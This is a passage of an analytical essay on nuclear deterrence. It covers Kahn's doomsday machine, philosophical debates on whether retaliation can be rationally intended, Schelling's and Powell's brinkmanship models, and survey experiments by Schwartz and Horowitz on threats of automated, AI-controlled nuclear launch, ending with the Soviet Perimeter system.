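In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn considered the most extreme commitment, a doomsday machine. It might cost $10 billion, sit deep underground and go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. He thought it came close to an ideal deterrent against a direct attack. He then listed six qualities that a planner should want in a deterrent, and the machine scored well on five. The table shows these results beside a rough assessment of automated retaliation with ordinary nuclear forces.

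| A deterrent should be | The doomsday machine, according to Kahn | Automated retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything could be | Very, though less so if the attack destroys many of the weapons |
| Inexorable | Neither pity nor enemy threats could stop it | The same, if the sensors, links and weapons survive and nobody can switch it off |
| Persuasive | Anyone could understand it | The adversary has to believe that the system exists and works |
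| Cheap | Probably cheaper than its rivals | An extra cost on top of the forces it would use |
| Non-accident-prone | The risk of accidents could be low | Depends on the sensors and the trigger condition |
| Controllable | No | Partly, since designers can limit the targets and add an off switch |

Kahn nevertheless rejected the machine completely. He wrote that one also has to consider what happens if deterrence fails, and that a failure of this machine would kill too many people too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. He would not have accepted a reliable human decision in place of the computer either. He doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

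A numerical example illustrates his objection and shows why planners need to consider how many people a war would kill as well as how likely it is. If an ordinary nuclear war would kill 150 million people and the machine would kill all three billion then alive, the machine would have to make war twenty times less likely just to keep the expected number of deaths the same.

Automated retaliation would use ordinary forces, so it largely avoids the complaint about killing everyone, but not the one about killing automatically. Kahn also raised an awkward question about existing arsenals. If it was unacceptable to risk the lives of everyone on earth to prevent a surprise attack, how many lives was it acceptable to risk? He reported that almost everyone he described the Doomsday Machine to disliked it, except some scientists and engineers who, in his view, had concentrated too much on making deterrence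 as effective as possible.

### Can a leader simply resolve to retaliate?

A state without an automated system might hope that its leader could make the same commitment by firmly resolving in advance to retaliate. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a rational person can do this.

Kavka imagined a state that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The attack and the retaliation would do enormous and roughly equal harm. The state knows that if the attack came, it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it would be right to form the intention but wrong to act on it.

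Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate. Such a person could swear to do it, but would know that when the time came they would have conclusive reasons not to. They could acquire the intention only by changing their own character, for instance through re-education that left them caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka called this self-corruption and thought it could be a duty.

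Kavka was writing mostly about morality. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out a parallel paradox about rationality, in which forming an intention serves one's ends but carrying it out does not. He adds that the two paradoxes coincide when the ends are good and the stakes are high enough.

David Gauthier tried to resolve the paradox in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Duncan MacIntosh reconstructs his argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) as follows. An action is rational if it best serves one's aims. Intending to retaliate best serves them because it will probably prevent an attack, so the intention is rational. But nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Retaliation must therefore also be rational, even though it does only harm once the attack has happened.

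As MacIntosh observes, this looks like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. In a fuller version, Gauthier proposed that people should judge their lasting dispositions by whether those dispositions serve their aims, and judge each action by the disposition behind it. On this view, retaliating is rational because the disposition to retaliate is worth having. MacIntosh credits the philosopher Mark Vorobej with an objection that seems very hard to answer, which is that the best disposition changes from retaliating to not retaliating once the attack has happened. If actions inherit their rationality from the best disposition, a person deciding after the attack should not retaliate, and a person who knows this beforehand still has the original problem of making a threat they would not want to carry out.

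Lewis thought the conclusion did not follow in any case: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He saw nothing inconsistent in approving of the first and condemning the second, though he found it sad that the first might cause the second.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the same separation with a story he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. If the man gives in, the robber might still kill the whole family to get rid of the witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and he says that torture is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee before the police arrive.

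The man was rational to take the drug, although he acted irrationally under its influence. Parfit called this rational irrationality. The story differs from nuclear deterrence in that the drug protects the man from threats and does not make him more likely to carry out one of his own. But in both cases, a sane person arranges in advance for something other than their own judgement to take over.

Gauthier later gave up much of his defence of deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) proposes a new test, under which it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves one better off than never having made it. Suppose a farmer gets a neighbour's help with this week's harvest by promising to help with the neighbour's next week. The promise passes the test, because keeping it takes some work but still leaves the farmer better off than harvesting alone. A threat that has failed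 does not pass, because in the two-move game a defender who carries it out ends up with −101, compared with −100 if it had made no threat.

Gauthier allowed an exception for policies. A firm that always punishes rivals for cutting prices may lose money punishing one rival but still gain from the policy as a whole. He would not extend this exception to what he called an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained. He acknowledged that, on this view, a rational person may be unable to make the one threat that would save them.

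Nuclear retaliation may not always be apocalyptic in this sense. Suppose a state's threat keeps the peace for fifty years, and then an enemy destroys the state's cities. Retaliating would add little to the state's losses, and the state would still have done better than if the attack had come fifty years earlier. Gauthier's argument applies better to a limited attack, because a state that still had most of its cities would probably lose them by retaliating.

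MacIntosh thought the whole dispute rested on a mistake. He believed that rationality sometimes requires people to change what they want, and that a leader in this position should come to prefer retaliation. This would remove the inconsistency, but it is close to what Kavka called self-corruption and would be difficult to do on purpose.

### Why a machine seems to escape the paradox

These philosophers disagree about what a person can rationally intend, but they have much less reason to disagree about machines. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the ways to deter an enemy without intending to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour, who analysed deterrence as a game, thought that Gauthier's original calculations made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out.

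Kavka's toxin puzzle helps to explain why. A rich donor will pay someone a million dollars tonight for sincerely intending to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make them ill for a day. They can keep the money without drinking it. By morning they will have no reason to drink, and because they know this tonight, it seems they cannot sincerely intend to. Gauthier imagines that they could instead be strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If the donor accepted this as proof, the person would surely agree to it. Gauthier thought this showed that a rational person might as well decide to drink and avoid an uncomfortable night. People who reject that conclusion can still agree that it would be rational to be strapped to the couch.

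MacIntosh writes that "you can arrange for what you can't directly intend." Building a machine that retaliates is a different action from retaliating, and it happens earlier. Whether it makes sense to build the machine depends on both how likely it is to fire and what would happen if it did. If the machine makes an attack very unlikely, a person can reasonably want it to exist while hoping it never fires.

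People still have to decide to build the machine, to switch it on and to leave it on. Before an attack, these are ordinary decisions about risk. Let a be the chance of an attack during a crisis with the machine off, a′ the chance with it on, and q the chance that it launches by mistake. If a mistaken launch would provoke a reply about as destructive as an attack, leaving the machine on makes sense only if, roughly,

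**a − a′ > q.**

In the two-move game, the chance of an attack without the device, a, is 1, so almost any machine looks worthwhile. If the real chance is 1 in 200, even a machine that prevented every attack would be worth leaving on only if its chance of a mistaken launch was below 1 in 200. Nobody knows either probability, but this difficulty is easy to miss in the game because the chance of an attack is set at its worst value.

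The paradox returns if the machine has an off switch. If the president is alive when the machine detects an attack and has a minute to cancel its response, leaving it on is a decision to retaliate, with the same payoff of −101 against −100 for cancelling. A rational president would cancel, and an attacker who knew about the switch could expect this. The commitment holds only if nobody can cancel the response once the attack has begun, either because the designers have made cancelling impossible or because everyone who could cancel is dead or out of contact.

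This is a serious problem for a system with a manual and an automatic mode. The president could safely be allowed to switch it off on a quiet day, since that would not give an attacker reason to expect the response to be cancelled later. But the commitment has to hold in the minutes after a warning of attack, which is also when a person would most want to check whether the warning was false. During those minutes, the system cannot be both fully inexorable and fully controllable, as Kahn wanted a deterrent to be.

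### When nobody can withdraw the threat

Schelling warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* that one side might commit itself to a position the other could not accept, making a breakdown likely. The danger is greatest when both sides commit themselves at once. If two states claim the same island, and each sets a machine to launch if the other lands troops there, neither has the last clear chance to avoid disaster once both sets of troops are on their way.

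Two machines that respond only to nuclear attacks on their own countries do not conflict in this way, because both sides can meet each other's demands indefinitely by not attacking. But the machines do link the two arsenals. If either machine launched by mistake, it would set off the other, and neither government could stop the exchange by accepting an explanation or an apology.

An adversary may also misunderstand which acts would trigger retaliation. Kahn considered a doomsday machine that would enforce a long list of American rules for Soviet conduct. He expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own. The longer such a list is, the more likely someone is to break a rule by accident or because they think it does not apply. Even a short rule against nuclear attack needs interpretation, because it is not obvious whether it should cover a warhead that explodes in space and disables electrical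 equipment on the ground, or an attack on a warship or an overseas base.

A human leader can decide that an event is not what the threat was meant to prevent. Gauthier, who wanted people to stand by their commitments, thought they could reasonably change their minds if the situation turned out significantly different from what they had expected. A machine can make such an exception only if its designers thought of it beforehand.

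The hardest case for commitment is an attack that the adversary's leaders did not choose. A commander might launch without permission, or a missile might launch because of a fault. Threats work by influencing decisions, and the government made no decision to launch. It might discover the launch within minutes and call to explain that it was unintended. A surviving president could weigh that message against the other evidence and might decide to wait, but a system in automatic mode would retaliate anyway.

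The best reply to these objections is to keep the trigger narrow. An adversary can very easily avoid triggering a threat that covers only nuclear attacks on the homeland. It only has to refrain from an act that no state has committed against another since 1945 and that normally takes a long series of deliberate steps. It can do so without withdrawing from anywhere, giving anything up or trusting anyone's intentions. A narrow trigger therefore answers the worry about incompatible commitments and most of the worry about misunderstood lines. It does not help with accidental or unauthorised launches, or with mistakes by the machine. It also works better for a machine that waits for nuclear explosions than for one that acts on warning, since an adversary might trip a warning system with a missile that carried no nuclear warhead.

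A narrow trigger also limits what the commitment can achieve. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a long-running dispute over whether nuclear threats are useful for coercion. Even the sceptics generally accept that a threat to retaliate for a major direct attack on a state's own territory can be credible without automation. They doubt threats made for other purposes, such as seizing territory or protecting an ally. Charles de Gaulle, for example, questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. If the sceptics are right, the two-move game exaggerates the credibility problem in the one case where a machine would be relatively safe. Where credibility is most doubtful, a machine would need a broader trigger, which an adversary could much more easily set off by accident.

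## Threats that leave something to chance

A state with a commitment device threatens certain retaliation, which is far more than most disputes between nuclear powers call for. Schelling (1980) gave a second answer to the credibility problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state that would never choose nuclear war can still do things that might start one, and an adversary who fears this may give way.

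He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A state that threatens retaliation in this way says something close to "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." If it said only that it may or may not retaliate, an adversary could work out which it would prefer when the time came. The uncertainty therefore has to come from something the state does not fully control, such as a false alarm, a mechanical failure or a panicking officer, and the threat can be credible even if nobody prefers war.

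Brinkmanship is coercion by raising a shared risk of a disaster that neither side wants. If two climbers are roped together near the edge of a cliff, neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can walk towards the edge, where the ground is loose, and make the other worry that he will slip. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the drop, where each step increases the chance of a fall by an amount neither climber knows. If the brink were a sharp edge, a climber could stand an inch away in perfect safety and would fall only if he chose to jump, so standing there would not frighten the other.

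For example, an armoured column sent to reopen the road to West Berlin could have created a risk of a much larger war, even though it could not have defeated the Soviet army. Soviet leaders could have ended that risk by letting the column through. Schelling also said that, in his opinion, the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

### How much risk a state will run

The political scientist Robert Powell developed formal models of brinkmanship, notably in his book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In a simple form, two states are in a crisis, and each round of it carries a probability r of catastrophe. In each round a state can stand firm or yield. Let w be the value to it of getting its way, s the value of yielding and d the value of catastrophe. At best, standing firm for one more round makes the other side give way, and is then worth (1 − r)w + rd. This is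 better than yielding as long as

**r < (w − s)/(w − d).**

The right-hand side is the state's critical risk, which compares what the state would lose by yielding with what it would lose in a catastrophe. It is the earlier threshold for deterrence, with yielding in place of not attacking.

Suppose one state is blockading another's port. For both states, getting their way counts as 0 and nuclear war as −100. Yielding counts as −5 for the blockading state and −20 for the port's owner, because the port matters more to its owner. Their critical risks are therefore 5 percent and 20 percent. If the risk of war is 1 percent in the first round and rises by one percentage point each round, the blockading state can stand firm for four rounds. In the fifth, running the risk is as bad for it as yielding, so it has no reason to go on. The port's owner wins, although neither state preferred war to yielding.

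The chance of getting through those four rounds is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 90 percent, so the two states have run a risk of nearly one in ten. That is about twice what the blockading state would accept in a single round. If it had known the other side's limit, it would have yielded at once and neither would have run any risk. States stay in such a contest because each hopes that the other's limit is lower. The critical risk is also a maximum, since it assumes that the other side will give way after one more round, and a state that is less confident of that should stop sooner.

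Schelling gave another reason to threaten a small risk of war rather than certain war. A threat can fail no matter how large it is, because the adversary may have misunderstood it or may be unable to call back its own commanders. A state that has committed itself to certain war must then fight or back down, while one that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

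### A roulette wheel and a dead hand

Schelling also imagined making such a threat with a machine, a small black box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and, with a known probability, set off total war. The owner would show the adversary that the box would run until the adversary met the owner's demands, and that the owner could not stop it. If the daily chance were 1 percent, the total risk of war would be about 7 percent if the adversary took a week to comply and about 26 percent if it took 30 days. The owner would face the same risk, so the daily chance would have to be small. Schelling suggested that a more automatic box might be less dangerous, because the adversary would have less reason to hold out hoping that the owner would lose his nerve.

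The box resembles automated retaliation, but it creates danger from the moment its owner starts it, and the adversary ends the danger by complying. A retaliation machine should create danger only if the adversary attacks. If it worked perfectly, it would respond to every attack and never launch otherwise. It would then leave nothing to chance and be a pure commitment, like the burned bridge and the discarded steering wheel.

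A real machine could fail to launch after an attack. That possibility weakens the threat, but the machine could still deter if the chance of a launch stayed above the adversary's threshold. The machine could also launch when there had been no attack, a danger Schelling compared to a watchdog that bites people who are not trespassing. The table uses invented probabilities to show why the two faults affect an adversary so differently.

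| Device and purpose | Chance of launch or war if the adversary complies | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's box, used to force a withdrawal | None once it has withdrawn | 1 percent a day |
| Perfect retaliation machine, used to deter an attack | None | 100 percent |
| Machine that fails half the time, used to deter an attack | None | 50 percent |
| Machine that launches by mistake in 2 percent of crises, used to deter an attack | 2 percent | 100 percent |
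| The same faulty machine, used to force a withdrawal | 2 percent | 2 percent |

Let r₀ be the chance of nuclear war if the adversary complies and r₁ the chance if it defies the threat. If defiance would gain it G and war would cost it L, compliance is the better choice when

**(r₁ − r₀)L > (1 − r₁)G.**

If r₀ and r₁ are equal, the left-hand side is zero and the adversary does better to defy, however frightened it is. Even a 30 percent risk of war gives it no reason to concede if conceding would not lower that risk, which is why the risk of a mistaken launch is so useless for coercion.

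The risk of a mistaken launch does less to weaken a threat of retaliation for nuclear attack. With G at 1 and L at 99, a 2 percent chance of a mistaken launch raises the probability of retaliation needed for deterrence from 1 percent to about 3 percent. A machine nearly certain to respond to an attack would still easily exceed that threshold. The risk of a mistaken launch would add nothing to deterrence, but it would endanger both countries.

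*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues more generally that a threat works only if its target believes that complying will avoid the punishment. Pauly cites the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that he is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and sometimes for keeping quiet, and so says what he likes. Pauly thinks governments often create this problem themselves, because steps that make a threat more credible can make it harder to promise restraint. He calls this the assurance dilemma. Handing the decision to a machine is an extreme case, because it removes the adversary's doubt about whether a leader would have the will to launch but leaves the leader unable to guarantee that the machine won't.

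Pauly adds two qualifications that help the machine's defenders. Targets will accept some risk of undeserved punishment if the punishment for defiance is much worse. Assurance is also usually easier when a state is trying to deter an adversary than when it is trying to make one undo something, because the side making a deterrent threat has not yet had to act. Both points add to the case for a narrow trigger.

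The switch that Lowther and McGiffin proposed could make the risk of a mistaken launch depend on the adversary's conduct. A president could turn on the automatic mode in a crisis and promise to turn it off when the adversary withdrew. The system would then be a version of Schelling's box, with false alarms in place of the roulette wheel. Lowther and McGiffin did not propose using the switch this way, and it would work poorly because nobody would know the odds of a mistaken launch and the adversary might wait for the president to turn the automatic mode off.

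Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accidental launch could strengthen nuclear coercion, because brinkmanship is meant to make the target feel at risk. That is plausible for a machine switched on only during a dispute, but much less plausible for one that runs all the time, unless false alarms became more frequent in a crisis. The adversary could then reduce the danger by helping to end the crisis.

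### Chance or human choice

In Schelling's theory, events can carry governments into a war that nobody chose. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), argue that theorists have made too much of this, because a leader still has to decide after an accident whether to respond with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missiles. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could still choose how to respond, and neither launched nuclear weapons. In Pauly and McDermott's version of Schelling's cliff analogy, a climber who slips will probably land on a ledge, perhaps injured, and can then decide whether to climb back up.

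This brings back the credibility problem, because a rational leader who keeps the choice would never start a nuclear war. According to Pauly and McDermott, Powell accepted much of this reasoning and thought that once both sides had invulnerable forces and leaders controlled escalation, only accidents or irrationality could leave anything to chance. Pauly and McDermott also criticise him for modelling the risk as growing simply because a crisis continues, when leaders can choose to increase it by mobilising forces or putting them on alert.

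Their own answer is that much of the uncertainty comes from the people making the choice. Leaders may misread a warning or lose control of their emotions. Anger tends to make people accept more risk and fear tends to make them accept less, and an adversary cannot know which will prevail. They also stress the desire for revenge, which the payoffs in the two-move game left out.

Pauly and McDermott support this with laboratory research on emotion and examples from many wars. The evidence makes it hard to believe that leaders in a nuclear crisis would calculate coolly, but it cannot show how often they would choose nuclear war, because no leader has faced that choice after a nuclear attack.

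A leader cannot easily exploit this uncertainty by pretending to be out of control. President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and in October 1969 he sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. Untrained crews loaded the bombers at one base, and two of the aircraft flew dangerously close to each other. But a senior North Vietnamese diplomat later said that his government had seen American troops leaving and concluded that Nixon's stick was getting smaller. Pauly and McDermott point out that Nixon might have failed even if the North Vietnamese had believed he was truly mad, because they could not have trusted him to stop if they gave in.

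Pauly and McDermott allow one exception to their claim about choice: "Barring a preexisting doomsday machine, leaders still must make a conscious choice". They add that the Russians came closest to building an automatic retaliation system. Such a machine would remove the points at which leaders could still stop. In 1962 the United States hurriedly turned early-warning radars south, and they were prone to false alarms. If a machine had been set to launch on their readings, no one could have decided afterwards whether to launch.

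Defenders of Schelling can reply that leaders already have less control than this contrast implies. Schelling pointed out that a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and whether the staff have finished a particular study. Subordinates with delegated authority may not decide as the president would. Several days of a nuclear crisis with little sleep would also test anyone's limits. Alerts can take matters further than leaders intend. In 1962, the American fighters that took off to meet the stray U-2 carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of standard alert procedures.

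Pauly and McDermott accept much of this. They count delegation as a case in which the leader no longer makes the decision, because someone else may make it instead. The reply therefore refutes the idea that a president or premier stays in control throughout, but it does not overturn their more basic point, since the officer with delegated authority is also a person who can hesitate. New technology may make such judgements harder even if machines never gain the power to launch. McDermott (2026) argues that new weapons, including artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles, increase time pressure and the risk of misperception.

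There is also some doubt about how often leaders deliberately leave anything to chance. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser have called brinkmanship a myth, arguing that leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott reply that the risk lies elsewhere, since a leader trying hard to stay in control may still fail. But if Fuhrmann and Sechser are right about what leaders want, few presidents would willingly switch on a machine to make an adversary fear that it might make a mistake.

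A state can create this kind of risk without a machine. Schelling described how Soviet aggression could raise tension and put American forces on alert, which would make a false alarm or a hasty decision more likely. The Soviet Union would then have a reason to hold back even if it was sure no American president would choose all-out war. If it eased the pressure, American forces could stand down and the danger would fall.

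## Whether an adversary would believe in the machine

Automated retaliation can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it and believes it is switched on. Field, reporting on the 2019 proposal, recalled the scientist in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, who tells the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. In the two-move game, the attacker knows about the device by assumption. A real government would have to persuade a suspicious enemy that a computer the enemy cannot inspect will launch when a leader might not.

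### How much belief is enough

The adversary does not have to be certain. Let b be the probability, in its eyes, that the machine is on and would work. If it is, only the survival of the weapons (s) matters. If it isn't, command (c) and willingness (w) matter too. The adversary's estimate of the chance of retaliation is then

**p = s × [b + (1 − b) × c × w].**

With the earlier invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation is 0.36 + 0.54b, where b is the attacker's confidence in the machine. An attacker who holds back only when retaliation is at least 50 percent likely will hold back once b reaches about 26 percent. If the threshold is 80 percent, b has to reach about 81 percent.

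Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that an adversary might consider backing down if it believed there was a reasonable chance of automation. But they think it would be difficult for a state to convince its adversary that the chance was that high.

### Why proof is hard

The obvious way to convince an adversary would be to show it the program. Schwartz and Horowitz consider this highly unlikely, because the adversary might find a weakness in the code. Seeing the program might not convince the adversary anyway, because it could not tell whether the same program was running in the bunker or whether the computer there was connected to the missiles.

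In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest a demonstration as one way to make the claim more believable, but this has a similar limit. A test could show that a computer's order can launch a missile, but not that no officer was standing by to cancel the order, or that the system would still be on a week later.

An adversary also has reason to doubt that any leader would switch the system on. Political leaders rarely like to give up control over important decisions, and giving up this one would expose their own country to the risks of a mistaken launch. The doubt is greatest when little is at stake. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have switched the system on would be easier to believe from a leader who was losing a war and needed to gamble, or from an autocrat known to distrust his generals. But an autocrat who will not trust generals with nuclear weapons may not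 trust programmers with them either.

Bluffing makes matters worse. A state that falsely claims to have the machine gets some of the deterrence without any risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose an adversary initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a state has one. Every state with a machine announces it, and so does a fraction β of the states without one. After hearing an announcement, the adversary should put the chance at

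**0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95β).**

If every state without a machine would bluff, β is 1 and the announcement changes nothing. If half would bluff, the chance rises only to about 10 percent. It reaches the 26 percent needed in the earlier example only if about 15 percent or fewer would bluff.

The fear of exposure might discourage bluffing. Leaders who make a public claim stake their reputation on it, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a state caught lying would find it harder to convince anyone the next time. How much this discourages bluffing depends on the threat. If a state threatens an automatic launch to keep another army out of a disputed province, that army can test the claim by marching in. But only a nuclear attack can test a promise to retaliate for one, and a government that has just suffered such an attack has little reason to protect its reputation.

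Even an honest announcement may later become false, because once the adversary believes in the machine, its owner can secretly switch it off to keep the deterrence while removing the risk of a mistaken launch. An adversary that realizes this will trust the announcement less. The driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken avoids this problem because the other driver can see that it is gone.

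Spies and intercepted messages might confirm that a state had built a machine and turned it on, and an adversary would probably trust its own agents more than a speech. But the owner cannot easily arrange for an enemy's spies to discover the truth, and if it managed to, it could also use the same channel to deceive them.

### The Estonia experiments

Nobody has observed how a government reacts to an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz asked people to imagine one. They registered their predictions beforehand and ran three survey experiments in Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia.

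The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, a person controls the launch. In the other, Putin announces that artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

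The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 British adults, about half of whom read each version. The automated version was strongly worded, telling readers that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without that sentence, because someone might be able to override a real system. In October 2024 they gave the milder wording to 117 Members of Parliament. Because this group was so small, they showed every MP both versions, in random order.

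The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Slightly lower, not significant | Support about 9 points lower |
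| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO did not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. In the 2023 survey, automation made no significant difference to any of these. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not, had already moved opinion about as far as it would go. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

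The most consistent result is that members of the public thought a computer was more likely than Putin to carry out the threat. The evidence that this made them back down is weaker. In 2023, between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing the line, whichever version they had read. In 2024, without the sentence about the computer's final decision, the difference between versions in willingness to cross it was no longer statistically significant. That does not prove the sentence caused the earlier effect, but it suggests that a system with an override may frighten people less than one that nobody can stop.

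### The puzzle of the MPs

The MPs thought the two threats almost equally likely to end in nuclear use, yet support for crossing the line was nine percentage points lower when a computer was in charge. In a sample of 117, that is about ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale, the average shifted by 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04, according to the preprint. Schwartz and Horowitz compared three outcomes among the MPs and found a significant effect on one. The journal article gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the nine-point difference, but a strict correction for three comparisons would require a value below about 0.017, so the finding is suggestive but not secure.

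Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the effect, if it is real. The first is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a computer, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. The second is that an MP who backed down could more easily defend the decision to voters by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system.

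The first explanation depends on more than the expected-value reasoning used so far. An MP who is sure that the risk is 39 percent and one who thinks it equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent face the same average risk, so someone who cares only about averages would treat the two cases alike. But many people avoid gambles with unknown odds, as Ellsberg argued in 1961. MPs may also have thought that a war begun by a computer would be harder to stop after the first weapon. The survey could not rule this out because it asked about the chance that Russia would use at least one.

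A threat works only if complying lowers the risk, so the answers about mistaken launches also matter. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived risk of crossing the line by 12.3 points and the perceived risk of staying behind it by slightly more. The MPs' averages imply that respecting the line would cut the chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 points with Putin in control and 11 with the computer. On these figures, automation gave neither group a better reason to comply. The people who became less willing to fight may have been more frightened without comparing the two risks.

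### Three accounts of the same research

Schwartz and Horowitz described this work in a May 2025 preprint, a January 2026 article in *International Organization*, and their August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. The main results are the same in all three, but the emphasis differs.

The preprint gives more attention to a third version of the threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to attack but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of people thought this vague warning would probably lead to nuclear use if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line was 54 percent after the vague warning and 45 percent after an explicit threat. Among MPs, making the threat explicit raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about four points, and adding the computer raised it by about another half a point.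 A leader hoping to influence those MPs would therefore have gained most of the available credibility by making an explicit nuclear threat, without building an automated system. The journal article moves this comparison to an appendix and concentrates on automation.

The August 2026 article gives the effect on public belief as over 13 points, rather than 12.3. It describes a sample of over 1,000 citizens, so the figure may come from the second survey. It also says the MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down. The journal says they were less likely to support crossing the line, which is more careful because an MP who stops supporting an attack may be undecided. The article acknowledges that the effects are modest, that most people's views did not change, and that MPs did not find the automated threat more believable.

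### What the experiments leave open

Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario tests coercion, with Putin threatening to use nuclear weapons first, against an enemy using conventional ones, to keep what he has seized. Lowther and McGiffin's machine would instead retaliate for a nuclear attack on the homeland. That threat is already more credible, so automation has less to add. Automation might matter more for a state whose leaders an enemy could easily kill. Schwartz and Horowitz leave both cases to future research.

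The experiments also did not test whether people would believe in the machine, because in the scenario intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's claim. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare strong forms of both threats. The results therefore show only how people react once they believe in the machine, and they cannot support the suggestion in the August article that partial belief would be enough. The earlier formula gives a reason to think it might be, but testing this would require a survey that varied how certain respondents were.

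It is also unclear whether the choice of Estonia makes the test easier or harder. Respondents should be harder to scare because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and could retaliate with its own weapons, and because Putin has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out. But Russia once built a partly automated system, which might make the scenario easier to accept. British MPs answering a questionnaire also differ considerably from the Russian or Chinese leaders who would have to believe in an American machine.

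### Perimeter, the secret system

The Soviet Union did not announce its Perimeter system, breaking Dr. Strangelove's rule that a doomsday machine cannot deter if it is kept secret. Perimeter could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership fell silent after a nuclear explosion. It became widely known only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Bruce Blair described it in the New York Times in 1993.

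One explanation is that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported this view in Wired in 2009, citing Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack might feel that he had to launch before American missiles killed him. If he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait to see whether the warning was real. Perimeter would then have restrained the more impatient people in Moscow, whether or not anyone in Washington had heard of it.

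This account explains the secrecy, and it fits a design that kept officers involved in the launch. But it is the recollection of someone who had helped build the system and might have wanted to see it in a good light. Ordinary military caution may explain the secrecy just as well. Perimeter relied on a small number of command rockets to send out the launch order, and an enemy who knew about them could have planned to destroy them or jam their signals. Revealing the system would have frightened the Americans, but it would also have helped them defeat it.

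Whichever explanation is right, the secrecy limits what anyone can learn from the Cold War about whether such a machine deters. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, but Perimeter could have deterred American leaders only if they knew about it, which would mean that American intelligence knew more than it has made public.

Russia has since been more open. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. His statement was official confirmation but not proof, and an adversary could not tell from it when Russia would activate Perimeter or how much the system would do by itself.

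### North Korea's automatic strike

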